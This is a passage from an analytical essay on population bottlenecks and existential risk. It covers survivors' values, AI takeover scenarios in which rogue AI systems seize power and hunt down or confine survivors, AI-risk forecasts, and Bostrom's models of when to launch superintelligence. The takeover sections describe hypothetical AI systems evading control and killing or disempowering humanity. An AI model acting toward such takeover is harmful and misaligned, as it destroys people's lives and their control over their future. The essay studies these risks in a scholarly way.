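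Some people also value cultural variety for its own sake. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of almost identical lives, each as good as possible. If variety matters in itself, that future might lack nearly everything of value. But a bottleneck would not produce such uniformity, and the survivors' descendants could create far more cultures over a very long future than have ever existed. Losing today's cultures would then be a small part of the total loss, unless each is irreplaceable, as a great painting is.

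### What would be lost for good

Cultures diversify again quickly. Within a thousand years of the fall of Rome, spoken Latin had turned into Portuguese, French, Romanian and many other languages. Institutions can change just as quickly. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands descended from the same Polynesian settlers as the Maori of New Zealand. Their islands were too cold for the crops their ancestors had grown, so they lived by hunting and gathering. Within a few centuries they had renounced war, while the Maori still fought often. So even if only a few communities survived a catastrophe, their descendants would not necessarily all live the same way.

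However, new variety would not restore what was lost. If every survivor spoke English, their descendants might speak a thousand languages five thousand years later, but all of those languages would come from English. Basque, which has no known living relatives, would be gone, and nobody could reconstruct it without records.

Records would preserve a great deal. Hebrew was revived as a spoken language from the 1880s onwards, after more than 1,500 years in which people hardly used it for everyday conversation. The revival was much easier because Jews had gone on reading and praying in Hebrew throughout. Scholars can also read Sumerian, though it has had no native speakers for almost 4,000 years. But nobody can read Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, because too few texts survive and nobody knows what language they record.

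The permanent losses would be languages without written records, oral traditions, works of art with no copies, and knowledge that communities had never written down. Survivors who could still read could recover a recorded language, legal code or philosophical argument if they cared enough to try. Even without records, they could probably reinvent general institutions such as courts and elections, since people have done so in many different societies.

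This somewhat weakens the moral argument for variety. If the survivors had no Quakers among them, some of their descendants could still conclude from old books or their own experience that slavery is wrong. A lost moral view can be rediscovered in this way, unlike a lost language. But the rediscovery might come too late, after a ruling group had gained the power to prevent further change.

The sampling also removes bad traditions. If a thousand random survivors have a 37 per cent chance of losing a rare, admirable tradition, they have the same chance of losing an equally rare, vicious one. Starting from a small group therefore doesn't necessarily make the outcome worse, but it does make it less predictable, because so much depends on what the founders happen to believe.

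### Would the survivors' values be worse than ours?

The philosopher Nick Beckstead calls a lasting change in how civilisation develops a "trajectory change". In his 2013 thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, he argues that such changes may matter enormously even when they fall far short of extinction, because a slight difference in how good the future is adds up over a very long time. A bottleneck could cause one if the survivors' values had a lasting effect on the civilisation they rebuilt.

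*Population After a Catastrophe* gives a reason to expect worse values after a recovery. If low birth rates persisted after a disaster, the societies that regained their numbers would tend to be those whose attitudes to having children had changed drastically. Most known cultures with high birth rates have some combination of poverty, poor education and limited rights for women. If recovery took thousands of years instead, people would have time to forget germ theory and women's rights, and bad values could become entrenched.

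Differences in growth rates could magnify such an effect. Suppose 1 per cent of the survivors belong to a sect that expects women to stay at home and have many children. If the sect grows by 2 per cent a year and everyone else by 1 per cent, it will make up half the population after about 470 years. This assumes that almost everyone born into the sect stays in it. In practice, growing groups usually lose members and become more like their neighbours. Mormons had very large families in the nineteenth century, but in a 2011 survey they reported an average of 2.6 children, compared with 1.8 for Americans in general.

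It is also unclear how long values suited to a poor farming society would outlast the poverty. Women in many countries gained education, paid work and political rights as those countries industrialised, and a rebuilt industrial society might change similarly. Haddad's counties show that founders' norms can keep places different from one another despite a shared national economy. But women's employment rose greatly throughout the United States over the same period, so these lasting differences don't show that the counties failed to change.

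Any stronger sense of responsibility among the survivors would have the opposite effect. People who had lived through a nuclear war might take much more care to avoid another. However, their descendants could lose that caution before they were able to build nuclear weapons again.

To judge whether the survivors' values would be worse, we also need to know how good the future would be without a bottleneck. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving civilisation should expect a future less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. On those figures, eliminating the risk to survival would add 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible future's value. Ensuring that any surviving civilisation reached the best feasible future would add 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent,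 which is 36 times as much.

The low figure comes from the number of things that could go wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with little suffering and no war. It could still fall far short if, for example, its inhabitants mistreated conscious beings that ran on computers, or if a good future ought to fill many more planets. The two philosophers suggest thinking of the future's value as a product of many factors. If ten factors each score 0.9 out of 1, the product is only about 0.35, and if one of the ten drops to 0.45, the total halves. A single bad institution that became permanent after a bottleneck could therefore be very costly. (A product of positive numbers leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as ones full of suffering.)

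Let V be the share of the best feasible future's value that humanity would reach on average without a bottleneck, and V′ the share it would reach after a bottleneck and a successful recovery. Then

d = 1 − V′/V

If our civilisation is heading for 10 per cent of what it could achieve (V) and a rebuilt one would reach 8 per cent (V′), the proportional loss (d) is 20 per cent. If the rebuilt civilisation would reach 12 per cent, d is −20 per cent, meaning it does better than ours would have done. MacAskill's pessimism makes a negative d easier to imagine, because a V of only 10 per cent leaves much more room for V′ to be higher than to be lower.

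More room for improvement does not make improvement likely, though. Reaching one of the best futures probably takes deliberate effort, and MacAskill thinks the best preparation is a state he calls "viatopia", in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible, and people make major decisions after careful reflection. A small, frightened and fairly uniform population would lack most of these conditions at first. Its descendants might recover them later, but a bottleneck seems more likely to make viatopia harder to reach than easier.

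Our present values may not be a high standard for judging a rebuilt civilization. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the suffering of farmed animals, tens of billions of which live in misery every year, may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare over recent centuries. Survivors would have no factory farms for a long time. If their descendants never built them, that difference could matter more than everything else they had lost, though a bottleneck would not make this especially likely.

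Only what the bottleneck itself changes belongs in d, in line with Greaves's distinction between bad news and actual harm. MacAskill says a world that narrowly avoids extinction is likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable, so we should expect its future to be worse than average. Likewise, survivors of a nuclear war come from a world reckless enough to fight one. But that recklessness existed before the war and would have harmed the future anyway, so it should not be counted in d.

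### How large is d?

The survivors' values would matter most if they lasted until someone had the power to make them permanent. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could happen when humanity first settles space, because the first settlers might claim nearly all the resources humanity could ever reach. If rebuilding took a few centuries or less, the survivors' descendants might reach that point with many of the survivors' beliefs intact. If it took ten thousand years, those beliefs would probably have changed beyond recognition, and customs formed during a long period of poverty could have replaced them.

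Having survivors from many regions would help keep d small, because they would bring more traditions. Separate communities would also help, since they could try different institutions and learn from one another's mistakes. So would libraries, if people kept reading them. A large d is most likely if nearly everyone comes from one group with a strict creed, the old books are lost or banned, and one government takes control of the whole rebuilt world before rival societies develop.

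The ranges below, like those for x and s, are judgements about averages, and particular cases could fall well outside them. No past society resembles this case closely enough to base a measurement on.

| Survivors worldwide | Plausible range for d | Main reason for the upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −20% to 50% | One or two communities shape everyone who follows |
| 1 million | −10% to 30% | Many regions lose all their people, and recovery takes centuries |
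| Hundreds of millions | −5% to 20% | Emergency governments and harsher values become permanent |

The middle of each range is above zero because a bottleneck permanently destroys some traditions and makes moral disagreement rarer, while its possible benefits depend mostly on luck. The range is widest for 10,000 survivors because the outcome would depend so much on who they were.

Even so, d adds about as much to the expected loss when there are many survivors as when there are few. If 10,000 people survive with a 40 per cent chance of rebuilding and d is 20 per cent, d adds 8 percentage points to B, the average share of the future lost, which is already 60 per cent. If hundreds of millions survive with a 93 per cent chance and d is only 10 per cent, d adds about 9 points to a B of 7 per cent. In the second case, more than half of the long-run loss would come from what happened to the survivors'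 institutions and values, even though enough people would be left to preserve most of the world's major traditions.

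## Would a catastrophe caused by AI leave survivors?

The ranges for x, s and d so far assume that the danger eventually passes and does not target survivors. Unlike a pandemic or a nuclear winter, an AI system with its own goals might seek out survivors, and it might still be running long after the disaster. Researchers use the term "AI takeover" for a scenario in which AI systems that act against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. Such systems could pursue survivors because they posed a threat, ignore them, or keep them alive.

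AI could also contribute to a disaster without taking over. If people used an AI system to help make a weapon, for instance, the survivors would have the same prospects as after any other war or plague.

Being scattered protects people much less against a pursuer than against a blind hazard. Suppose 800 groups survive, and each search has a 90 per cent chance of finding any given group. One search would miss about eighty groups. After four searches, there would be a 92 per cent chance that none remained undiscovered. A blind hazard is more like a single search. Rodriguez's calculation, in which hundreds of separate groups made extinction very unlikely, therefore doesn't carry over to a system that keeps looking. (Some groups might be so well hidden that no number of searches would find them.)

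### Four possible outcomes

An AI catastrophe could end in at least four ways.

| Outcome | Long-run prospects | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Humanity has none | p_E |
| A remnant survives and is free to rebuild | The same as after any other bottleneck of that size | p_B, with x, s and d as before |
| A remnant survives, but an AI system holds the resources | Nobody can rebuild while the system keeps control | p_B, with s close to 1 |
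| People survive in large numbers without control of their future | These depend on what the AI system does | None, because this is not a bottleneck |

Survivors would be free to rebuild only if the AI system had stopped working or had never taken control. People might have defeated it after enormous losses, or it might have broken down once nobody was maintaining its power supply.

If an AI system controlled the land, materials and energy that survivors needed, they could not multiply and rebuild, so the usual argument for recovery would fail. It would hardly matter how many people survived or what they knew. If the system never gave up control, s would equal 1 − x, and B, the average share of the future lost, would be 1.

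Let f be the probability that, if some people survive, an AI system permanently holds the resources. The chance of rebuilding is then (1 − f) times what it would otherwise be. The earlier ranges imply that a million free survivors would have a 56 to 94 per cent chance of rebuilding. If f is 90 per cent, the chance falls to between 6 and 9 per cent.

This assumes that whatever the AI system does with the future is worthless. But a civilisation of AI systems with good lives might preserve some of the future's value, as Greaves's definition of extinction allows. On a view like Frick's, which values humanity's continuation for its own sake, even captive survivors might preserve something that extinction would destroy.

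### When is the loss permanent?

Survival is not the same as recovery, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, emphasise. They distinguish three permanent endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse, and "permanent human disempowerment", in which people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it. Avoiding one of these does not mean avoiding the others. If p is the probability of an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints after it, then the total existential risk is

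p(1 − Q) + R

where R is the probability of reaching one of the endpoints without such a catastrophe. People might, for example, gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take them back. The quantity 1 − Q is similar to B, except that it leaves out partial losses such as d.

A low Q can be misleading by itself. Suppose there is an 8 per cent chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 2 per cent chance of an irrecoverable one, so Q is 80 per cent. A safety measure then reduces these chances to 2 and 1.5 per cent. Q falls to 57 per cent, even though the chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe has fallen by a quarter.

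Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that a failure to recover by some date does not prove that a loss is permanent. Anyone who claims that it is permanent has to explain why recovery would remain impossible. For a remnant under AI control, the reason might be that the system can repair and copy itself, while the survivors can't build anything to rival it. But the system could eventually break down or come into conflict with other AI systems. If its control lasted 100,000 years on average, and the survivors faced only the natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of outlasting it. This estimate does not consider whether the Earth would still be habitable by then.

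The paper recommends preparing for recovery before any crisis, with independent backups, alternative communications and ways to run essential services without AI. These would help most if survivors were free to rebuild. It also recommends guarding against a gradual loss of control by keeping human expertise and workable alternatives to AI, so that people can still reverse their decisions to delegate.

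### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants forecast AI catastrophe and AI extinction separately. They were experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of people within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Scott Alexander points out on his blog Astral Codex Ten that this is not literal extinction. The table gives the median forecasts for AI and the ratio of the extinction forecast to the catastrophe forecast.

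| By | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 2030 | AI experts | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| 2050 | Superforecasters | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| 2050 | AI experts | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| 2100 | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| 2100 | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The 18 and 25 per cent are not estimates of x, because x applies only after a bottleneck, and most disasters that kill over 10 per cent of people would leave billions alive. The extinction forecasts also include disasters that kill everyone at once, which belong in p_E. They would count 4,900 survivors as extinction even if the population later recovered, and would exclude a population of 6,000 that died out in 2150.

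A ratio of medians can also differ from the typical forecaster's ratio. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 2, 10 and 20 per cent, and the chance of extinction at 2, 0.1 and 1 per cent respectively. The medians are 10 and 1 per cent, which gives a ratio of 10 per cent. But the three people's own ratios are 100, 1 and 5 per cent, with a median of 5 per cent.

Comparing AI with nuclear war is more informative, since the same problems affect both ratios. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent, almost twice their figure for AI, but the chance of extinction from nuclear war at only 0.074 per cent. The ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk is therefore about 2 per cent for nuclear war, compared with 18 per cent for AI. They evidently thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to kill nearly everyone. Astral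 Codex Ten suggests this may be because AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

The forecasts are not very reliable. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. In a separate public survey, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 per cent to one in 15 million when the organisers presented the question differently. Experienced forecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody knows how much less.

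### Would an AI system spare people?

Participants who thought extinction unlikely often pointed out how widely people are spread. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to peoples who have no contact with the rest of the world. To get below the tournament's threshold, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. These participants saw little reason for an AI system to kill that many people, since remote villagers could not threaten it and space has far more resources than Earth. They also expected people to fight back.

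Others replied that an AI system might invent technologies that nobody has yet thought of, so the difficulty of reaching everyone today may be a poor guide to what such a system could do. A system whose goals did not include human survival might also make the Earth uninhabitable in the course of some other project, much as people destroy an anthill when they build a road. This could happen even if people posed no threat to the system, and living somewhere remote would not protect them.

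Ryan Greenblatt considers these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that an AI takeover would lead to literal extinction about 25 per cent of the time and would kill about half of all people on average. His estimate of the chance of extinction has three parts:

- About 15 percentage points come from industrial expansion that makes the Earth unliveable.
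- About 5 points come from the takeover itself, because killing people might help the AI system win power or keep it.
- About 4 points come from AI systems that actively want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them.

The risk from industrial expansion would be higher if sparing people took more time and resources. Greenblatt thinks that keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources an AI system could eventually reach in space. A system might accept that if its training had left it with a slight concern for people, or if it expected another powerful party, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it for sparing them. He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at 85 per cent, and the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at 20 per cent, since the system might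 be in a hurry, for example, or be competing with other AI systems.

One reader who commented on the post gave only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI system would care even a little about humans. Another, in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, argued that a system that did care a little would not necessarily use even a little of its resources to spare them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, if sparing the Earth meant giving up one galaxy, a system might prefer the galaxy, even though it is a tiny fraction of the total. The same reader added that if slight motives do matter, harmful ones could matter too. For example, a system with a slight wish to make the Earth more beautiful might remake it in a way that killed everyone.

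Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, not merely having a weak preference. He pointed out that even people with fairly utilitarian views would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. This definition meets the objection, but it makes the 85 per cent harder to justify, because a system trained on human writing could pick up some concern for people without that concern affecting its decisions when a galaxy is at stake. Human behaviour is only weak evidence of what such a system would do.

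### Few deaths or nearly everyone

In a later response, *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects an AI takeover to kill either relatively few people or everyone. He doubts that an AI system would kill billions and then leave the rest alone, because people who saw that its activities were about to make the Earth unliveable would fight back desperately. They would either defeat it or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals, for example, keep deaths down in an epidemic until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can soar.

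He compares this with airliner crashes. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts kills about half the passengers. The comparison is weak because humanity is spread over a planet, more like thousands of separate aircraft than one. But the conclusion might still hold if an AI system could adapt to whatever had protected people. In Hanson's analysis, a disaster is likely to leave a few survivors only if people differ widely in their ability to survive. Living on a remote island makes a person much safer from a virus, but not from a system that can change its approach until it reaches the island.

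Levin puts the chance that superintelligent AI causes extinction, or leaves a tiny number of people alive as if in a zoo, at 29 per cent. He gives an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer. So if it kills more than 1 per cent, there is about a 78 per cent chance that it kills everyone or nearly everyone. He also doubts that a rogue system would weigh what it would give up by sparing people as rationally as Greenblatt supposes, since present systems that defy their users often seem to behave irrationally.

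Under either estimate, any survivors would probably not be free to rebuild. Levin's tiny remnant would be captive. Greenblatt's definition of a takeover requires the AI system to hold effectively all power, so even in the 75 per cent of cases where he expects humanity to avoid extinction, people would have lost control of their future. The system might even keep them in a shelter while it destroyed the environment outside. For this reason, he thinks the difference between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover should hardly affect anyone's decisions, though it would matter enormously to the people alive at the time.

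### Forecasts since 2022

Tournament participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost about $35 million, but according to a leak, training GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $63 million. They also expected that it would take until about 2060 for AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thought in 2023 that GPT-4 was already close to passing. AI systems have since gone from mostly answering questions to carrying out long tasks with software tools.

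The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, so these misses alone are not a strong reason to put more trust in the experts' higher estimates of AI risk. Accuracy over three years may also be weak evidence of accuracy in forecasts for 2100.

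Some forecasters became more worried as AI improved. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6 per cent in summer 2022 to 15 per cent a year later. But when the tournament's organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, most kept their original forecasts.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

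The difference between 3 and 25 per cent does not show that experts' estimates rose in four years. The 2026 question covered a much wider range of outcomes and was not limited to AI. The respondents had chosen to work on these risks, usually because they already considered them serious. One critic said that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, and an organiser accepted that this was fair for an event on existential risk.

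The survey had no separate question about extinction, but some respondents addressed it in their comments. One put extinction below 10 per cent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about. Respondents also disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One would not have counted a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. If all of the median 25 per cent came from AI takeover, and Greenblatt's one-in-four chance of extinction given takeover is right, extinction would account for only about 6 of the 25 percentage points. In the other 19, people would survive but would not regain control of humanity's future.

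## How is the argument used to decide how fast to develop powerful technology?

If a new technology might destroy humanity's future, that is a reason to develop it slowly and make it safer first. But during the delay, people will keep dying from diseases the technology might have cured, and other dangers will continue. Whether the delay is justified depends largely on whether future generations count, or only people alive now.

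### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each star supported ten billion people, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10^13 potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 per second. This seems to be an overwhelming reason to develop technology as fast as possible.

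Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay we could realistically cause would last only years or decades. He says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the settled future would last T years and be equally valuable in each of them, and humanity has a probability P of reaching it. A delay of D years that raises this probability by Δ changes the expected value from PT to (P + Δ)(T − D). The delay is worthwhile if

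D < TΔ/(P + Δ)

Since P + Δ cannot exceed one, the right-hand side is at least TΔ. If T is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, TΔ is ten million years. If humanity starts with a 50 per cent chance of success, the right-hand side is nearly twenty million years.

The result depends on the future being very long. If continuing risk cut the expected future to four centuries, as in one of Thorstad's examples, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify only about four years of delay. The delay also has to reduce the risk, which it won't do if nobody uses the time to make the technology safer.

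### Adding bottlenecks to the calculation

To illustrate the formula from the first section, suppose a technology has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone (p_E) and a 2 per cent chance of causing a bottleneck (p_B). The table compares a gloomy view of the survivors' prospects with a hopeful one.

| View of survivors' prospects | x | s | d | Share of the future lost in a bottleneck (B) | Total expected loss (L) |
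|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.9% |
| Hopeful | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.1% |

By Bostrom's reasoning, removing the danger completely would be worth a delay of about 19 million years on the gloomy view and 11 million on the hopeful one. A fifty-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced L by just five millionths of a percentage point. Someone who accepts a billion-year future will therefore choose safety over speed whatever they believe about survivors.

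Their beliefs about survivors matter much more when they have to choose which danger to work on. Suppose an engineered disease has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 2 per cent chance of causing a bottleneck, while an AI system has a 0.5 per cent chance of killing everyone and no chance of causing a bottleneck. On the gloomy view, the expected loss from the disease is 1.02 per cent of the future, about twice the loss from the AI system. On the hopeful view it is 0.22 per cent, less than half the loss from the AI system. The disease is the worse danger whenever B is above 0.2.

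### The best time to launch for people alive now

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also considered a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway. This person has a reason to want fast progress, since people alive today can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) develops this idea in detail for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day.

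His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent a year, which implies an average of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 more years of life. If q is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

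(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any q below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how much medicine improves, and would be 33 per cent if a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years. Bostrom later told a reader that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 per cent if its assumptions hold, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable.

The next model allows the launch to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces q. With each year of waiting, about one person in forty dies and misses the chance of a very long life, but everyone else faces a safer launch. Waiting stops being worthwhile once q falls to

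(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

The threshold is about 19 per cent if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and about 3 per cent if it removes half. The table shows the best waiting times for several starting risks.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
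| 95% | 31 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years instead of 31. A reader who recoded the model found the mistake, and the formula also gives 31.) Waits are short when safety improves quickly, because the work is soon done, but they can also be short when it improves slowly, because waiting achieves little. Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

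Other assumptions can change the answer considerably. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the basic model favours an immediate launch. If people discount future years of life by 3 per cent a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, immediate launch is best again. Adding some risk aversion as well makes the best wait 4.4 years, after which the launch would still have a 48 per cent chance of killing everyone.

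Bostrom then distinguishes the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. In his examples, risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first few months of the pause and 25 per cent a year for the next year, then more slowly. The best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years.

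In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the risk is 20 per cent now and falls by 5 per cent a year until then. If nobody can change when AGI arrives, the best pause is about nine months. If developers can speed up, it is best to build AGI as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years.

He also considers tests that help developers judge how dangerous a system is. With such tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

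Bostrom says no particular policy follows from these models alone. A pause might come too early, drive development underground or become a permanent ban. He is least worried about a leading developer voluntarily using its lead to pause and take more precautions, since that pause ends when competitors catch up. But he thinks any such lead is now only a few months.

### Why survivors' prospects hardly matter on this view

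On a person-affecting view, a bottleneck with very few survivors is almost as bad as extinction. The quantities x, s and d hardly change the total, because they mostly concern people not yet born.

In the worked example, the loss to existing people is about p_E + p_B, or 3 per cent, on both the gloomy and the hopeful view. This is more than the long-run loss of 1.9 or 1.1 per cent. Ignoring future generations makes a bottleneck less bad in absolute terms, but worse relative to extinction.

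Bostrom notes that q, the chance that everyone dies, could instead stand for the expected fraction of people who die. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* used this to attack the simple model, in which a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is exactly as bad as certainly killing 97 per cent of people, if the rest then live for 1,400 years. The reader expects nearly everyone to find the second option horrible. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could keep humanity going. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people chosen by lottery differently from allowing technology to progress, and that the second option leaves people with very unequal lives.

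The comparison shows how much the model leaves out. Three per cent of humanity is about 240 million people, who would probably rebuild if they were free to do so. In the long-run formula, killing 97 per cent of people might slightly reduce the expected value of the future, whereas a 97 per cent chance of extinction removes nearly all of it.

### Häggström's criticism

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the conclusions of Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects first to counting only people alive today. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the impersonal analysis for later, but Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom deny responsibility for the result. He holds Bostrom accountable for choosing what to publish now and what to postpone, especially since politicians might use the paper as a guide.

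Häggström also objects that the models measure well-being and largely leave out what people want. Many people care about future generations. He expects that an ordinary person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He also criticises the paper for not mentioning consent. He thinks unanimous agreement is too much to ask for, but that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

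In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers readers who made similar points. He thinks the person-affecting view may deserve some weight alongside other moral views, so he works out its implications separately, but he does not claim that it is correct. He thinks a preference that the world should not end belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he postponed. On consent, he points out that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. Similarly, one can study how a launch would affect people without deciding who should have the authority to approve it.

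This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery is still misleading. A patient who agrees to surgery risks only their own life, while a launch would also risk the lives of everyone who refused.

The objection about preferences is also stronger than the later models suggest. Bostrom represents aversion to risk with a number, γ, which measures how quickly extra years lose value as a life gets longer. His main estimate, from research in health economics, is 0.26. If we apply this to the simple model without discounting, the highest worthwhile risk is

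1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − γ)

or about 93 per cent, barely below the original 97. To refuse a 10 per cent risk, someone would need a γ of about 0.97. So if most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk, as Häggström expects, either 0.26 is far too low for gambles of this kind or people care about much more than the length of their own lives.

Another reader tested what happens if people care a little about future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, people who care only about themselves do best to wait eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, leaving them about 1,000 years, they could wait about 11 years, and the risk would fall to about 6 per cent. The case for a quick launch therefore depends heavily on leaving out future people.

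Bostrom argues that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. A critic replied that hardly any politician would be indifferent if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Both can be right, because most people seem to give future generations some weight, though much less than total utilitarianism does.

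### When delay increases the danger

Waiting can add risk as well as lose time, which matters even to someone who cares only about the long-run future. Goff (2025) explains the distinction between a "state risk", which persists for as long as technology stays at a given level, and a "transition risk", which comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established. The yearly chance of a nuclear war is a state risk, and the chance that superintelligence goes wrong at launch is a transition risk. If a successful launch would end the state risks, each year of delay exposes humanity to them for another year.

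Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by Binder that balances the two. Let h be the yearly risk from other hazards. The chance of getting through both dangers keeps rising for as long as

(yearly fall in q)/(1 − q) > h

When q is small, this means waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay reduces AI risk by more than the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose AI risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, while other hazards have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future each year. The best wait is then about 22 years, by which time AI risk is just under 1 per cent. For the same AI risk, an immediate launch is best under Bostrom's basic person-affecting model, because ordinary mortality of 2.5 per cent a year takes the place of the 0.1 per cent risk from other hazards.

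The possibility of a bottleneck weakens the case for waiting if hazards other than AI could cause it, and strengthens the case if an AI disaster could. The table gives an example of each case, using the two values of B from the worked example and AI risks that fall by a tenth each year.

| Which hazards can cause a bottleneck | Best wait if B is 0.06 | Best wait if B is 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Other hazards only (0.1% a year) | 35 years | 26 years |
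| AI only (8% at launch) | 24 years | 32 years |

In both rows, other hazards have a 0.02 per cent chance of causing outright extinction each year. The chance that AI kills everyone starts at 10 per cent in the first row and 2 per cent in the second. If the AI would prevent survivors from rebuilding, B for an AI disaster is close to 1, and the best wait in the second row rises to about 38 years. So someone who becomes more worried about bottlenecks may want AI either earlier or later, depending on which disasters they expect to leave survivors.

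These waits assume that safety work continues throughout and that success would remove all the other hazards. If superintelligence did nothing to prevent nuclear war, for instance, launching it early would not reduce that danger. But Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous by helping people make biological weapons, which would raise h and favour a shorter pause.

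### Growth and risk in economic models

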